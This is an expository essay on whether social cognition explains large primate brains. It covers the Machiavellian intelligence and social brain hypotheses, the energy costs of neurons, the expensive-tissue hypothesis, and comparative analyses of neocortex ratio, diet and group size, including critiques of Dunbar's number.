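# Did modelling others pay for large brains? The social brain and Machiavellian intelligence hypotheses, and what they imply for AI agents

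## Two social explanations for large brains

The social intelligence hypothesis holds that living among members of their own species (conspecifics) created much of the pressure that led some animals, above all monkeys, apes and humans, to evolve greater cognitive ability than others. Its supporters usually argue from the brain because it uses so much energy. An adult human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but consumes about 20% of the body's energy. *The Social Brain Hypothesis* (Dunbar, 1998) starts from that disproportion and argues that brains would not have grown larger without some benefit to offset the energy they use.

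Large brains may have evolved because they helped animals deal with one another. A monkey that can predict what its neighbours will do, and use the prediction to outwit them or work with them, may leave more offspring than one that cannot. Biologists have developed two main versions of this idea. According to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, the benefit that outweighed the drawbacks of a large brain came from manoeuvring among rivals and allies, including deceiving them and spotting their deceptions. According to the social brain hypothesis, which the British evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar developed, the benefit came from keeping track of relationships and maintaining them in bonded groups, whose members stay together through lasting individual ties. Dunbar looks for the effect mainly in the neocortex, the outer part of the mammalian brain that neuroscientists associate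 with reasoning.

### How the idea arose

Before the 1980s, most researchers assumed that intelligence evolved to solve physical problems, such as finding food and getting at it, remembering safe places and noticing danger. The slogan for human evolution was "Man the tool maker", and complex society looked like a by-product of technical skill. In *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, Byrne recalls a few early dissenters. In 1953, Michael Chance and Allan Mead, thinking of the manoeuvres of male baboons, suggested that social challenges might select for intelligence. In 1966, Alison Jolly made her case from the lemurs she studied in Madagascar, primates only distantly related to monkeys, which had a rich social life but seemed inept at anything technical. This was hard to explain if intelligence produces society, so Jolly suggested that complex social living came first and general intelligence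 grew out of it.

Nicholas Humphrey, a Cambridge psychologist, reached much the same conclusion ten years later and, according to his postscript, learned of Jolly's paper only afterwards. Most later versions build on the argument in his paper, *The social function of intellect* (Humphrey, 1976). He observed that laboratory apes show impressive powers of creative reasoning, yet nobody had seen wild apes need them. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains had abundant food, few predators and little to do except eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees fish for termites with probes, but they learn this by trial and error or by copying. Humphrey also thought that evolution trims abilities that far exceed what an animal's life demands, much as Henry Ford supposedly ordered worse kingpins after learning that those in scrapped Model Ts had years of life left. He concluded that something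 in an ape's natural life must be hard enough to need this intellect, and proposed that it was dealing with other apes. The idea had come to him while he worried about monkeys in bare laboratory cages, who had no objects to handle but had each other "to manipulate and to explore".

Dealing with a companion is harder than dealing with a termite mound because the companion reacts. Humphrey compares social life to chess, where each move affects the opponent's next one and a player must search a branching tree of possible replies. A monkey in a troop has worse evidence than a chess player, since what it observes is ambiguous and soon out of date.

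He admitted that he could prove little. His thesis predicts that species with more complex societies should be more intelligent, but he named two cases that might not fit: wolves, which are very social but perhaps not clever enough, and orang-utans, which are clever but not very social. There were also no agreed measures of social complexity or intelligence. The gorilla observation is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a visitor who sees no hard foraging in two months may have missed the bad season.

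In 1988 Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten reprinted these early papers alongside new studies in a book called *Machiavellian Intelligence*. They took the name from the primatologist Frans de Waal, who had used quotations from Machiavelli in 1982 to explain how chimpanzees choose allies. Readers often take the name to mean only ruthless competition and deception. Byrne points out that Machiavelli also advised his prince to be friendly, cooperative and generous, "just until it paid not to be so". Machiavellian intelligence therefore includes grooming a future ally and making up after a fight, as well as deception. Hopper, van de Waal and Caldwell (2018), in *Celebrating the Continued Importance of “Machiavellian Intelligence” Thirty Years On*, call the competition-only reading a common misconception and give it as one reason some researchers now prefer "social intelligence" or "social brain".

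According to Dunbar, the evidence for the social explanation was at best anecdotal at this stage, while the existing quantitative evidence favoured the ecological one. *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (Dunbar, 1992) reported that group size correlated with relative neocortex volume, while his ecological measures did not. He took this to mean that the neocortex's processing capacity limits how many relationships an animal can monitor at once, and that a group exceeding this limit becomes unstable and starts to break up. He extended this to selection, arguing that if a habitat calls for larger groups than a species can hold together, the species can move in only by evolving a larger neocortex.

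### Outmanoeuvring or bonding

For years the two names were nearly interchangeable. Dunbar still wrote of the "social brain (or Machiavellian Intelligence) hypothesis" in *The social brain*. The versions differ on which skill led to more offspring.

Byrne gives a good example of Machiavellian behaviour. A young monkey sees an adult keeping some food to itself and screams as if under attack. Its high-ranking mother rushes over and drives the adult off, so the youngster gets the food at its rival's expense.

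In Dunbar's version, the benefit of a large brain is that it helps keep the group together. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, describe how primates solve an ecological problem, chiefly predators, by living in cohesive groups, which in turn requires a large brain. Some animals want to keep feeding when others want to rest, and unless some give way the group drifts apart, as herds of hoofed animals regularly do. So a monkey needs the self-control to put off its meal, and it needs to maintain its particular friendships. In *What’s So Social about the Social Brain?*, Dunbar contrasts these long-term bonds with the interactions between strangers that most laboratory studies of social behaviour examine.

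Dunbar and Shultz think the Machiavellian version fails by itself. They ask why an animal would stay in a group whose members exploit it. They also argue that if exploiting neighbours drove the evolution of large brains, deer and antelope, which gather in large herds on rich pasture, should be cunning and large-brained, and they are not. The herds are a weaker objection than they appear. Byrne's version requires animals that know each other as individuals and treat each other differently, which members of a passing herd mostly do not, so he never predicted large brains there. The question of why animals stay is a better objection, though Humphrey had an answer: the group is a school in which the young learn how to survive. The two explanations still differ in how animals benefit. A trickster's advantage depends on how clever everyone else is, whereas an animal in a cohesive group is safer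 from leopards whether or not its companions are its intellectual equals, provided they can all hold the group together.

Both social explanations have rivals. Supporters of ecological hypotheses say that food or habitat selected for large brains. In 1998 Dunbar distinguished three forms of this claim: fruit is patchier and more short-lived than leaves and takes more memory to find; a large range requires a large mental map; and some foods, such as termites in a mound or pulp in a hard case, take skill to extract. The cultural brain hypothesis is that brains grew to acquire, store and manage knowledge, much of it learned from others. These explanations overlap. Byrne asks, for example, whether an ape that learns a feeding technique by watching a companion is using a social or a physical aptitude.

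### When a larger brain pays

Under all these hypotheses, larger brains spread through a population only while the extra size adds more offspring than it takes away. Let B(s) be the number of offspring an animal gains from a brain of size s, and C(s) the number it forgoes to grow and feed that brain. In these terms, slightly larger brains spread while B′(s) > C′(s), where the dash marks the rate of change, and brain size stops increasing where the two rates are equal.

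Selection favours a larger brain only while the next unit of brain adds more young than it takes away. Suppose one extra gram lets a female raise 0.2 more young over her life, but its drawbacks leave her with 0.1 fewer. A second gram adds another 0.1 and takes away 0.15. A female with both grams raises 0.05 more young than one with neither, but 0.05 fewer than one with a single extra gram, so the second gram never spreads. Showing that a large brain is useful, or even that its total benefits exceed its total drawbacks, does not explain why it is as large as it is.

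Brain tissue needs much of its energy whether or not the animal uses the capacity it provides. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* notes that animals cannot reduce the brain's energy supply even when they starve. An ape that needs to outguess a rival once a month must feed the tissue every day, so either those rare occasions must benefit it a great deal or the tissue must also be useful in between.

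Humphrey argued that the returns on practical cleverness run out, just as even Einstein could not score more than 100% in a school exam. The returns on social cleverness need not run out, because the examiners get cleverer too. If outwitting others brings more offspring, the heritable ability to do so spreads, the average opponent improves, and it again becomes an advantage to be slightly cleverer. Humphrey called this a ratchet. It could leave a whole population with brains that take a great deal of energy to grow and run, without giving any individual an edge over the others. He expected lack of time to stop the process eventually. An animal that spends all morning on social business must be twice as productive in the afternoon, and at some point settling an argument takes more time than the animal can spare.

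### What selects for a brain and what makes one affordable

B and C invite different kinds of explanation: B concerns what makes extra brain useful, and C concerns what makes it easier to grow and maintain. In many disputes in the literature, the two sides are discussing different kinds. Dunbar (1998) considers it unlikely that large brains "will evolve merely because they can". A rich diet or a big body may be necessary for a large brain without explaining what the brain is for.

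Fruit-eating primates have larger brains for their body size than leaf-eaters. Finding fruit may take memory, which would select for larger brains. Or fruit may be a richer diet that leaves a mother more energy to put into a growing fetus, in which case something else selected for larger brains. Either would produce the same correlation, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, sort theories of human evolution by the question each one answers. They classify the expensive tissue hypothesis, on which a smaller gut freed energy for the brain, as an explanation of mechanism, and both social hypotheses as possible answers to what problem the brain solved. Dunbar (2024) goes further in a short retrospective, *The social brain hypothesis*, and accuses the minority of researchers who find no link between brain size and group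 size of confusing constraints with causes.

Dunbar is right that making brain tissue easier to sustain does not by itself select for larger brains. But it does change the size at which selection stops enlarging them. If two species face the same social problems and one can sustain brain tissue more easily, that species should end up with the larger brain. *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates* (Song, Griesser and van Schaik, 2025) makes a case of this kind. Birds and mammals with the simplest diets and societies still have much larger brains for their size than fishes with more complicated lives, and the paper attributes the gap to warm bodies and generous provisioning of the young. What Dunbar calls a constraint can therefore be a large part of why brain size differs between species.

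### What "repaid by social modelling" requires

Modelling a partner means using an internal representation of another individual to predict what it will do, and "partner" here covers opponents as well as friends. To say that such modelling repaid the expense of a large brain is to assert three things at once:

- Brain tissue is costly.
- Social skill raises reproduction.
- The added tissue does the social modelling.

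Researchers test the three claims with quite different evidence, and any of them could fail while the others hold. The safest seems to be that extra brain tissue uses substantial resources. If it used almost none, there would be nothing for the benefits of a larger brain to offset.

The claim about reproduction has some direct support. Dunbar and Shultz cite studies of wild baboons in which females with more social partners lived longer and had more offspring. This correlation could also arise because healthy females attract more partners, and it does not show whether the sociable females had larger brains.

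The hardest part to show is that the extra tissue does the modelling. Brains also see, steer limbs and regulate the body, and Byrne remarks that no part of the brain is a dedicated thinking machine. Better social skills can apparently evolve without larger brains, as Duke Today (2013) reported of some lemur species. Skilful behaviour also doesn't show how much modelling an animal is doing. Byrne thinks that good perception, a good memory and quick learning are enough for most animal politics, so long as the animal can tell group members apart and remember their ranks, their friendships and who has helped it before. The screaming youngster may once have screamed for some other reason, found itself alone with the food, and learned from the coincidence.

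### Terms the tests depend on

Big animals have big brains, partly because a bigger body takes more brain to run. Biologists therefore use relative brain size, the ratio of a species' brain size to the size expected for its body weight. If a species' body weight predicts a 100-gram brain and its brain weighs 150 grams, it scores 1.5. A species with a 15-gram brain and a predicted 10 grams gets the same score, though it has only 5 extra grams rather than 50. Byrne therefore uses the ratio to gauge how heavy a burden the brain is, and the absolute number of neurons and connections to gauge its computing power.

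Theory of mind means modelling a partner by attributing beliefs, desires or intentions to it. The Duke team offered lemurs of six species food from a watched or an unwatched plate, and lemurs from species with large groups were more likely to steal behind the person's back, according to *Social animals have more social smarts* (2013). These lemurs may have been reasoning about what the person could see, but they would have behaved the same way if they had simply avoided food that a face pointed at. A blindfold can distinguish these explanations because a blindfolded person can face the plate without seeing it, and few of the lemurs seemed to understand what a blindfold meant. Theory of mind can also be nested, as in "I think that you think that I will run". Game theorists call the number of steps the depth of reasoning. A level-0 agent does not reason about its partner's thinking, a level-1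 agent treats its partner as level 0, and so on.

Related species tend to resemble each other, which complicates comparisons between them. If a single ancestor had a large brain and lived in large groups, its ten descendant species may show both traits, but they don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence that the traits are linked. Phylogenetic comparisons account for this shared ancestry, often by using differences between close relatives. For instance, *Colobus* and *Piliocolobus* are sister genera of African monkeys, and *Piliocolobus* lives in larger groups. That difference arose after the two lines split, so a biologist can compare it with any difference in brain size that arose over the same period and count the pair as one observation. The result is still a correlation. Dunbar and Shultz, who firmly defend the social brain hypothesis, acknowledge that virtually every study in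 the field has this limitation.

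## What brain tissue costs an animal

The human brain uses 20% of the body's energy at rest. An adult's brain runs on about 17 watts, or roughly 350 kilocalories a day, and *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) puts this at more than ten times the amount expected from its weight. Brain tissue needs about 22 times as much energy as the same weight of muscle, according to Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate*. The brain makes up 2–3% of body mass in mice, monkeys and humans, but it uses 8% of a mouse's energy, 13% of a monkey's and 20–25% of a human's, according to *From a Demand-Based to a Supply-Limited Framework of Brain Metabolism*.

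Neuroscientists get most of these figures by measuring how much glucose the brain takes up from the blood. This is a good guide to the brain's energy use because the brain runs almost entirely on glucose and stores very little. In positron emission tomography (PET), a volunteer receives a radioactively labelled version of glucose. Brain cells take it up like ordinary glucose but cannot break it down past the first steps, so it collects where cells are using the most glucose, and a scanner detects the radiation.

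Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, combined PET and magnetic resonance imaging data to estimate the brain's glucose use from birth to adulthood. At birth the brain accounts for 52.5% of resting metabolism in boys and 59.8% in girls. In both sexes, this share peaks at about 65% at around four or five years of age, when the brain accounts for about 43% of a child's total daily energy use. By then the brain has nearly finished growing, but it has its greatest density of synapses, the junctions between neurons, according to *Using the Gibbs Function as a Measure of Human Brain Development Trends*.

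Children's bodies grow most slowly at the ages when their brains use the most glucose. Kuzawa and colleagues take this as support for the idea that body growth slows to leave energy for the brain. If so, a large brain both requires more food and delays the age at which an animal can breed. The timing fits well, but it comes from one species, and something else could have set it. For example, a child who needs years of learning before it can feed itself might do better to stay small, however much energy its brain uses.

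### Energy per neuron

The energy used by a gram of brain varies between species. Researchers used to assume that larger brains contain larger neurons, each of which needs more energy. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, tested this on the six species for which she had both glucose measurements and neuron counts. The table gives her results, converted to kilocalories at her rate of 4 per gram of glucose.

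| Species | Brain mass (g) | Neurons | kcal a day per gram | kcal a day per billion neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.42 | 71 million | 0.92 | 5.4 |
| Rat | 1.8 | 200 million | 0.71 | 6.3 |
| Squirrel | 5.5 | 472 million | 0.62 | 7.3 |
| Macaque | 87 | 6.4 billion | 0.37 | 5.1 |
| Baboon | 149 | 10.9 billion | 0.46 | 6.2 |
| Human | 1,509 | 86 billion | 0.32 | 5.6 |

The number of neurons rises more than a thousandfold from mouse to human, while the energy used per neuron varies by a factor of 1.4 and shows no trend with brain size. Larger rodent brains use less energy per gram because their neurons are larger, so each gram contains fewer of them. Larger primate brains mainly have more neurons of about the same size. A primate therefore has many more neurons than a rodent with an equally heavy brain, and Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain's 20% share of the body's energy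 use simply reflects how many neurons humans have.

Six species is a small sample, and the average of about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons combines very different cells. About 80% of a mammal's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. By her figures, a billion extra neurons there would need less than 1 kilocalorie a day, while a billion extra in the cerebral cortex would need about 15.5. The average works for whole brains only because mammals keep a fairly constant ratio between the two kinds of neuron. This matters for Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, which is mainly about growth in the neocortex, where extra neurons use about two and a half times the average energy.

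Her kilocalorie figures are probably also somewhat high. She estimates that a human brain uses 516 a day, but 17 watts is about 350, and the oxygen measurements in the same paper convert to about 370. Her estimate may be higher than the oxygen-based one because the brain does not burn all the glucose it takes up.

### What extra neurons would cost an ape

Herculano-Houzel estimates that an orangutan has about 30 billion neurons, a third as many as a human. At 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, its brain needs 180 kilocalories a day. In months when fruit is scarce, a female takes in at most about 1,800 kilocalories a day, so her brain uses about 10% of them. If she had twice as many neurons, her brain would need 360 kilocalories. If she ate no more, the rest of her body would have to run on 1,440 kilocalories instead of 1,620. To keep the rest of her body at 1,620, she would have to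 eat 1,980 kilocalories, which is 10% more. Orangutans feed for four to five hours a day, so at the same rate she would need another 24 to 30 minutes, in months when orangutans already lose weight.

*Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons* makes a similar argument about great apes in general. Because feeding time is limited and raw food provides little energy, an ape can support a very large body or a great many neurons, but not both.

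Evolution can enlarge a brain gradually, though, rather than doubling it in one step. A female with 10% more neurons than her neighbours has 3 billion extra and needs 18 more kilocalories a day. That is 1% of her lean-season intake, or less than three minutes of feeding. We should weigh this extra energy against the benefit of being slightly better at dealing with the neighbours. The amount looks small, but its effect on her offspring depends on the season. When fruit is plentiful, 18 kilocalories may make no difference to her, while in a lean month they come out of the reserves she is surviving on. We therefore can't work out how many offspring she forgoes from the kilocalories alone.

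### Standing cost and the cost of thinking

The ape burns the 18 kilocalories whether or not she uses the extra neurons, and using them adds little. Jamadar and colleagues reviewed brain-imaging studies and concluded that goal-directed thinking raises the brain's glucose use by only about 5% over rest. *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* (Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka, 2025) gives a similar figure and puts the increase for the whole body at about 1%. A human brain uses 15 or so kilocalories an hour, and concentrating for that hour adds less than one. In the laboratory, professional chess players did not use significantly more energy during a match than when sitting at rest, despite the popular belief that players burn 6,000 kilocalories a day during tournaments.

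A resting brain uses so much energy because it is still active. In grey matter, which contains the neurons' cell bodies and most of their synapses, signalling between cells takes about 70% of the energy. Much of this signalling continues when a person has no task to do, and a task makes some regions busier and others quieter. Neurons probably can't stop firing altogether, since Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka cite evidence that occasional firing prevents toxic by-products from building up. Hungry mice keep up the same rate of firing in the visual cortex and save energy only by holding their neurons' resting voltage less steady. Losing consciousness saves far more, with anaesthesia cutting the brain's consumption by around 45%, but an animal that has to watch for predators can't stay unconscious for long.

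Constant focus would raise the brain's energy use by about 5%, or about 17 kilocalories a day. The neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey argues that even small increases mattered to our ancestors. In Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025), he says people feel tired after mental effort because their ancestors evolved where food was scarce and any extra use of energy was dangerous.

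The 5% is an average, and learning a new skill seems to use more energy than practising an old one. Jamadar and colleagues also rank social cognition among the kinds of thinking that use more energy, above simple visual tasks. A more serious problem is that the studies compare a task with rest, when people's minds wander through memories and plans, and some of those thoughts are surely about other people. The comparison therefore cannot show how much energy social thinking uses, only that an animal would save very little by replacing it with whatever its brain does otherwise.

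Evidence that monkeys use their brains to predict one another is therefore weaker support for the social hypotheses than it first appears. An animal that has a large brain for any reason, perhaps for remembering where fruit ripens, can also use it to predict its neighbours, which takes some time but almost no extra energy. It would do so even if the social benefits were far too small to have offset the energy the brain tissue uses.

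### A smaller gut

In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler asked how human ancestors met the constant energy demand of a larger brain. Humans have much larger brains than other apes, but their resting metabolism per kilogram did not appear to be any higher, which suggested that some other part of the body used less. Aiello and Wheeler proposed that this was the gut, which also uses a lot of energy. Under their expensive-tissue hypothesis, a richer diet needed less digesting, so the gut could shrink and leave energy for a larger brain. As evidence, they reported that brain size and gut mass were negatively correlated across 18 species of monkeys and apes, including humans.

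*Energetics and the evolution of human brain size* (Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler, 2011) compared organ sizes in 100 mammal species, 23 of them primates. It controlled for body mass without fat, since fat adds weight without requiring larger organs. Species with larger brains had less fat, but their guts and other organs that use a lot of energy were no smaller. The paper suggests that fat and brains are alternative protections against starvation, because an animal can live off its reserves or be clever enough to find food when it is scarce.

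According to the abstract, this refutes the hypothesis. Isler and van Schaik were more cautious in a later review, *How Humans Evolved Large Brains* (2014). They rejected the trade-off as a general rule for mammals or primates but allowed that it might still explain the difference between humans and great apes, for which they thought good data on ape bodies were lacking. They also mentioned guppies that evolved smaller guts when researchers bred them for larger brains.

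A trade-off between organs can be hidden when animals are compared, because those that get more food may have more of every organ. Similarly, people who spend more on housing have less left for cars, but households with expensive houses probably also have expensive cars, because some households are richer. *Elevational Variation in Organ Size and Brain–Viscera Energetic Trade-Offs* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this sort of pattern in toads from three altitudes on the Tibetan Plateau. Toads with relatively large brains had larger guts, livers and kidneys. The only trade-off was between brains and ovaries, at the middle altitude, and it only just reached statistical significance. With so many organs and altitudes to compare, one such result could easily be due to chance.

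Shirley Bezerra, Helle and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling*, looked for a trade-off between the brain and other tissues within humans. They scanned 70 young women of South Asian ancestry, a population with relatively little muscle and small organs, in which they expected any trade-off to be easier to see. They inferred investment in the brain from several brain measurements and used a statistical method meant to estimate its causal effect on other tissues, not just a correlation. The estimates were negative for lean tissue (−0.41, 95% interval −1.13 to 0.23) and for fat (−0.56, 95% interval −2.46 to 2.28). Both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with a trade-off, with none, and with the reverse. The study left out the gut because it moves during a scan and blurs the image.

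The starting point of the hypothesis has also weakened. *The aorta in humans and African great apes* describes humans as having a larger total energy budget than great apes, which would reduce the need to save energy on their guts. Humans do have small guts and little muscle for primates, as *Effects of brain evolution on human nutrition and metabolism* (2007) notes, but they also eat an energy-rich diet, which would favour a small gut whatever the size of their brain.

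### Eating more or breeding less

*The Expensive Brain* (Isler and van Schaik, 2009) proposes the expensive-brain hypothesis, which holds that an animal can meet the energy needs of a larger brain by taking in more energy, by using less on something else such as digestion, movement, growth or reproduction, or by some combination of these.

Some evidence fits the first route. Primates with higher resting metabolism for their size tend to have larger brains, and by one estimate, differences in metabolism account for up to 35% of the variation in relative brain size among primates. The correlation doesn't show which caused which, a problem that also arises with fruit-eating primates.

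A large comparison of mammals found that relatively large-brained species produce fewer young a year than their smaller-brained relatives. Larger brains go with slower maturation in species that bear a single well-developed infant, as monkeys do, and with smaller litters in species that bear helpless young. The exceptions are some carnivores in which other group members help to feed the young. These species can have large brains and still produce more offspring in less time, because the mother no longer provides all the energy herself. Martin and Isler's *The Maternal Energy Hypothesis of Brain Evolution* likewise concentrates on the energy a mother supplies up to weaning, when much of the brain gets built.

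The expensive-brain hypothesis is hard to refute as a whole because it allows the energy for a larger brain to come from many sources. Failure to find a trade-off with one organ leaves all the other sources open. The hypothesis becomes testable when it predicts which source a particular kind of animal should use. The litter-size result is a good example, and it also comes closest to measuring offspring, which is what matters for selection.

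Like Song and colleagues, Isler and van Schaik think that much of the difference in brain size between species comes from how well each can meet the demands of a large brain. They also think that some species cannot benefit from one. Small animals that predators often catch may die too young to make use of a slow-growing brain.

### Metabolism without size

All these tests use brain size as a proxy for the energy a brain uses, but a breeding experiment in Poland suggests that this energy use can change without a change in size. The researchers bred one line of mice for high resting metabolism and another for low, until the two rates differed by 50%. Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities*, found that the high-metabolism mice had larger guts, livers, hearts and kidneys, but not larger brains. They still learned faster. In automated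 cages they were quicker to work out which bottle held sugar water, and another group of them was quicker to learn to avoid a bitter one. A stronger appetite for sugar probably doesn't explain the difference, because the high-metabolism mice drank no more sugar water than the others and also learned faster in the test with the bitter bottle.

A follow-up by Goncerzewicz, Bonda-Ostaszewska and colleagues (2025), *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus*, examined the part of the brain that forms new memories. The hippocampus was the same size in all the lines. In the high-metabolism mice it had more densely packed neurons than in mice bred at random, and more of an enzyme that cells use to get energy from oxygen. Because mice from one line are relatives, the team compared the six lines rather than individual mice, which gave borderline p-values of 0.05 for neuron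 density and 0.09 for the enzyme. Counting each mouse separately would have given a p-value below 0.001 for neuron density, an analysis the team calls erroneous. The neurons were also not significantly denser than in the low-metabolism line. The learning results are firmer, but nobody has measured how much energy these brains use.

Perl, Coto and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*, measured how much energy the brain uses in 11 ant species that eat seeds and live in broadly similar ways. They removed whole brains from workers and recorded how fast each consumed oxygen. The species with the largest brain, at 0.229 milligrams, used 1.64 microwatts. A species with a brain half that size, 0.114 milligrams, used 1.76 microwatts. The brain's share of resting metabolism ranged from 38% in one of the small species to 6% in the largest. A brain cut off from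 its eyes and antennae may not behave normally, though its oxygen consumption held steady during the recordings.

Ant species with larger colonies had larger brains, but their workers were larger overall and their brains did not use more energy. Someone who had only weighed the brains might have reported support for the social brain hypothesis. Ants are a poor test of that hypothesis, since workers are usually sterile and don't compete with one another to breed as monkeys do. But they are a good test of whether brain size is a reliable measure of energy use, and here it was not.

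Brain size is a tolerable guide to the brain's energy use among primates but a bad one between primates and rodents. In Herculano-Houzel's data, energy use per gram of brain differs by up to 1.4-fold among the three primates and by almost threefold across all six species. Among mice of a single species, brain size may not reflect a change in energy use at all. The brain's share of body weight is also an unreliable guide, since it is much the same in mice, monkeys and humans although their brains use very different shares of the body's energy.

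Random errors would only make a real link between social life and the brain's energy use harder to detect. But in the ants, energy use per gram fell as workers got bigger, and workers were bigger in larger colonies, so the error varied with colony size, the trait under test. Researchers who compare brain sizes to estimate how much energy social life demands have to assume that nothing similar happens in the species they study. They can seldom check, because few studies have measured how much energy animals' brains use.

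## Comparisons across primate species

Most tests of the social brain hypothesis compare brain sizes, despite these doubts about what brain size measures. In a typical comparison, each species or genus (a group of closely related species) is one point on a graph. If social life enlarged primate brains, species with more demanding societies should have larger brains.

### Dunbar's neocortex ratio

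Dunbar's 1992 finding that group size rises with relative neocortex volume came from 36 genera of monkeys, apes, lemurs and their relatives. He used brain volumes that Heinz Stephan and two colleagues had published in 1981, and most later studies have relied on the same collection. He divided the volume of each genus's neocortex by the volume of the rest of its brain to get its neocortex ratio, C, and compared this with N, the average number of animals in a group. Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, gives the line that fits best, using base-10 logarithms:

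log N = 0.093 + 3.389 log C

Group size rises steeply along this line. The predicted group size is about 13 for a genus whose neocortex is twice as large as the rest of its brain, and about 51 for one whose neocortex is three times as large. The ratio accounts for 76% of the variation in group size. Humans have a ratio of 4.1, about 50% higher than any other primate, which gives a predicted group size of 148. This prediction is the origin of "Dunbar's number", usually rounded to 150.

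The fit is impressive, but Dunbar tried several measures of relative neocortex size and kept the one that fitted best. The other measures also predicted group size reasonably well, though their predictions for humans ranged from 108 to 249. He did not allow for shared ancestry either, so he had fewer than 36 independent data points.

### Diet in place of group size

In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* (Springer Nature Communities), Alex DeCasien recalls learning about the social brain hypothesis as an undergraduate and finding Dunbar's graphs convincing. As a doctoral student, DeCasien found two studies that contradicted each other. One reported that monogamous primates had the largest brains relative to body size, and the other reported that species in which several males and several females live and mate together did. Both teams took their result as support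 for the social brain hypothesis, which predicts larger brains in more complex societies but does not specify which mating system is more complex.

DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, repeated the comparison with many more species, controlling for body size and ancestry. They found that diet predicted brain size, but mating system and group size did not. Across more than 140 species, fruit-eaters had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eaters, according to WGBH's *What gave some primates bigger brains?* (2017). The same report compares two South American monkeys that share the rainforest and live in groups of about ten. Howler monkeys sit and eat leaves, while spider monkeys, which have larger brains, set out in small parties after sunrise to look for ripe fruit.

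The comparison between howlers and spider monkeys depends on what counts as a group. In *What Relative Neocortex Size Tells Us About Social Evolution*, Dunbar places spider monkeys among the primates that live in very large groups and split up to feed. The two differ in both diet and social life if the group is the whole community, but only in diet if it is the feeding party.

DeCasien also accepts that fruit could matter either as a mental challenge or as a source of energy.

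### Two sets of records, two answers

In *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, Powell, Isler and Barton ran the same analysis, with the same brain sizes, on two large compilations of field records. Their models included body mass and five features of how a species lives: diet, group size, home range (the area it covers), whether it is active by day, and whether it lives on the ground. With the first compilation, species with larger brains had larger home ranges and were more often active by day. With the second, only home range was statistically significant. When they restricted both compilations to the same species, diet became the significant predictor in the first, and home range was still the significant predictor in the second.

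These disagreements are easier to understand given how little variation in brain size was left to explain after accounting for body mass. Body mass alone accounted for 77% of the variation with the first compilation and 73% with the second. Adding all five features raised these figures to 80% and 75%. Because the social and ecological explanations could account for only two or three additional percentage points, modest errors in the field records could change which one had more support.

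Group size appeared in only two of the seven best models, and only alongside home range, diet and daytime activity. But when Powell and colleagues kept only the species in Stephan's collection, the best model included group size with both compilations. They used whole-brain size throughout, so this change came from the choice of species, not from measuring the neocortex. They suspect that Stephan's sample happens to favour the social brain hypothesis. They don't conclude that home range explains brain size either, because it goes together with fruit-eating and they could not separate the two.

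Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, looked at how much the results depend on which predictors a researcher includes. They used 40 species and six predictors: the number of females in a group, the number of males, the age at which females mature, lifespan, the share of fruit in the diet, and how often field workers have reported innovations. They ran a model for each of the 63 possible combinations of one or more predictors, once for whole-brain size and again for neocortex size, always controlling for female body weight. Each predictor appeared in 32 of the 63 models for each brain measure.

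Fruit significantly predicted whole-brain size in 26 of its 32 models, but never neocortex size. The number of females significantly predicted neocortex size in all 32 models and whole-brain size in 4 of 32.

Wartel and colleagues conclude that nothing currently justifies singling out any of these hypotheses. This seems right for whole-brain size. For the neocortex, their results support the social brain hypothesis more than their conclusion suggests, since the number of females mattered whatever else they included. But this is one result from one set of 40 species, many of them from Stephan's collection, rather than 32 separate confirmations.

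They also reran published analyses with different data. DeCasien's link between fruit and brain size was no longer significant when they updated the diet and other records, and group size became significant when they replaced the brain measurements. Dunbar's number fell from 150 to 22 after they added data and allowed for shared ancestry. Its 95% prediction interval ran from a millionth of a person to about 310 million people, so we can't use this kind of comparison to work out how large a natural human group is.

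### Variation within a species

Many primates have no single typical group size. Powell and colleagues cite one population of yellow baboons with groups of 8 to 44 animals. Across all baboon populations, estimates of group size vary about twentyfold and estimates of home range about a hundredfold. Comparisons across species reduce this variation to one average per species.

*Assessing sources of error in comparative analyses of primate behavior* tests whether variation in group size within species undermines Dunbar's result. In its sample of 23 primate species, 30% of the variation in group size was within species. The correlation between group size and neocortex ratio remained when the researchers allowed for this variation, so using species averages does not seem to have created it. But 23 species are too few to answer Powell's objection that the correlation might disappear in a larger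 sample.

### Constraint or selection

Dunbar and Shultz think that critics who compare group size with diet as explanations for large brains are asking the wrong question. In *Four errors and a fallacy*, they argue that richer food makes a larger brain possible to sustain but isn't the reason for having one, and ask "how big a brain do you really need to eat a fruit?" They add that an animal that already had a large brain might use it to forage better.

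Dunbar and Shultz also reject the contrast between social and ecological explanations, because they see living in groups as a defence against predators. For example, chimpanzees do not live in the forest south of the Congo River, although the food supply there would not prevent it. Dunbar and Shultz attribute their absence to the presence of both lions and leopards, since apes can apparently cope with one but not both. They also argue that in large, slow-breeding animals, survival affects lifetime reproduction more than fertility does.

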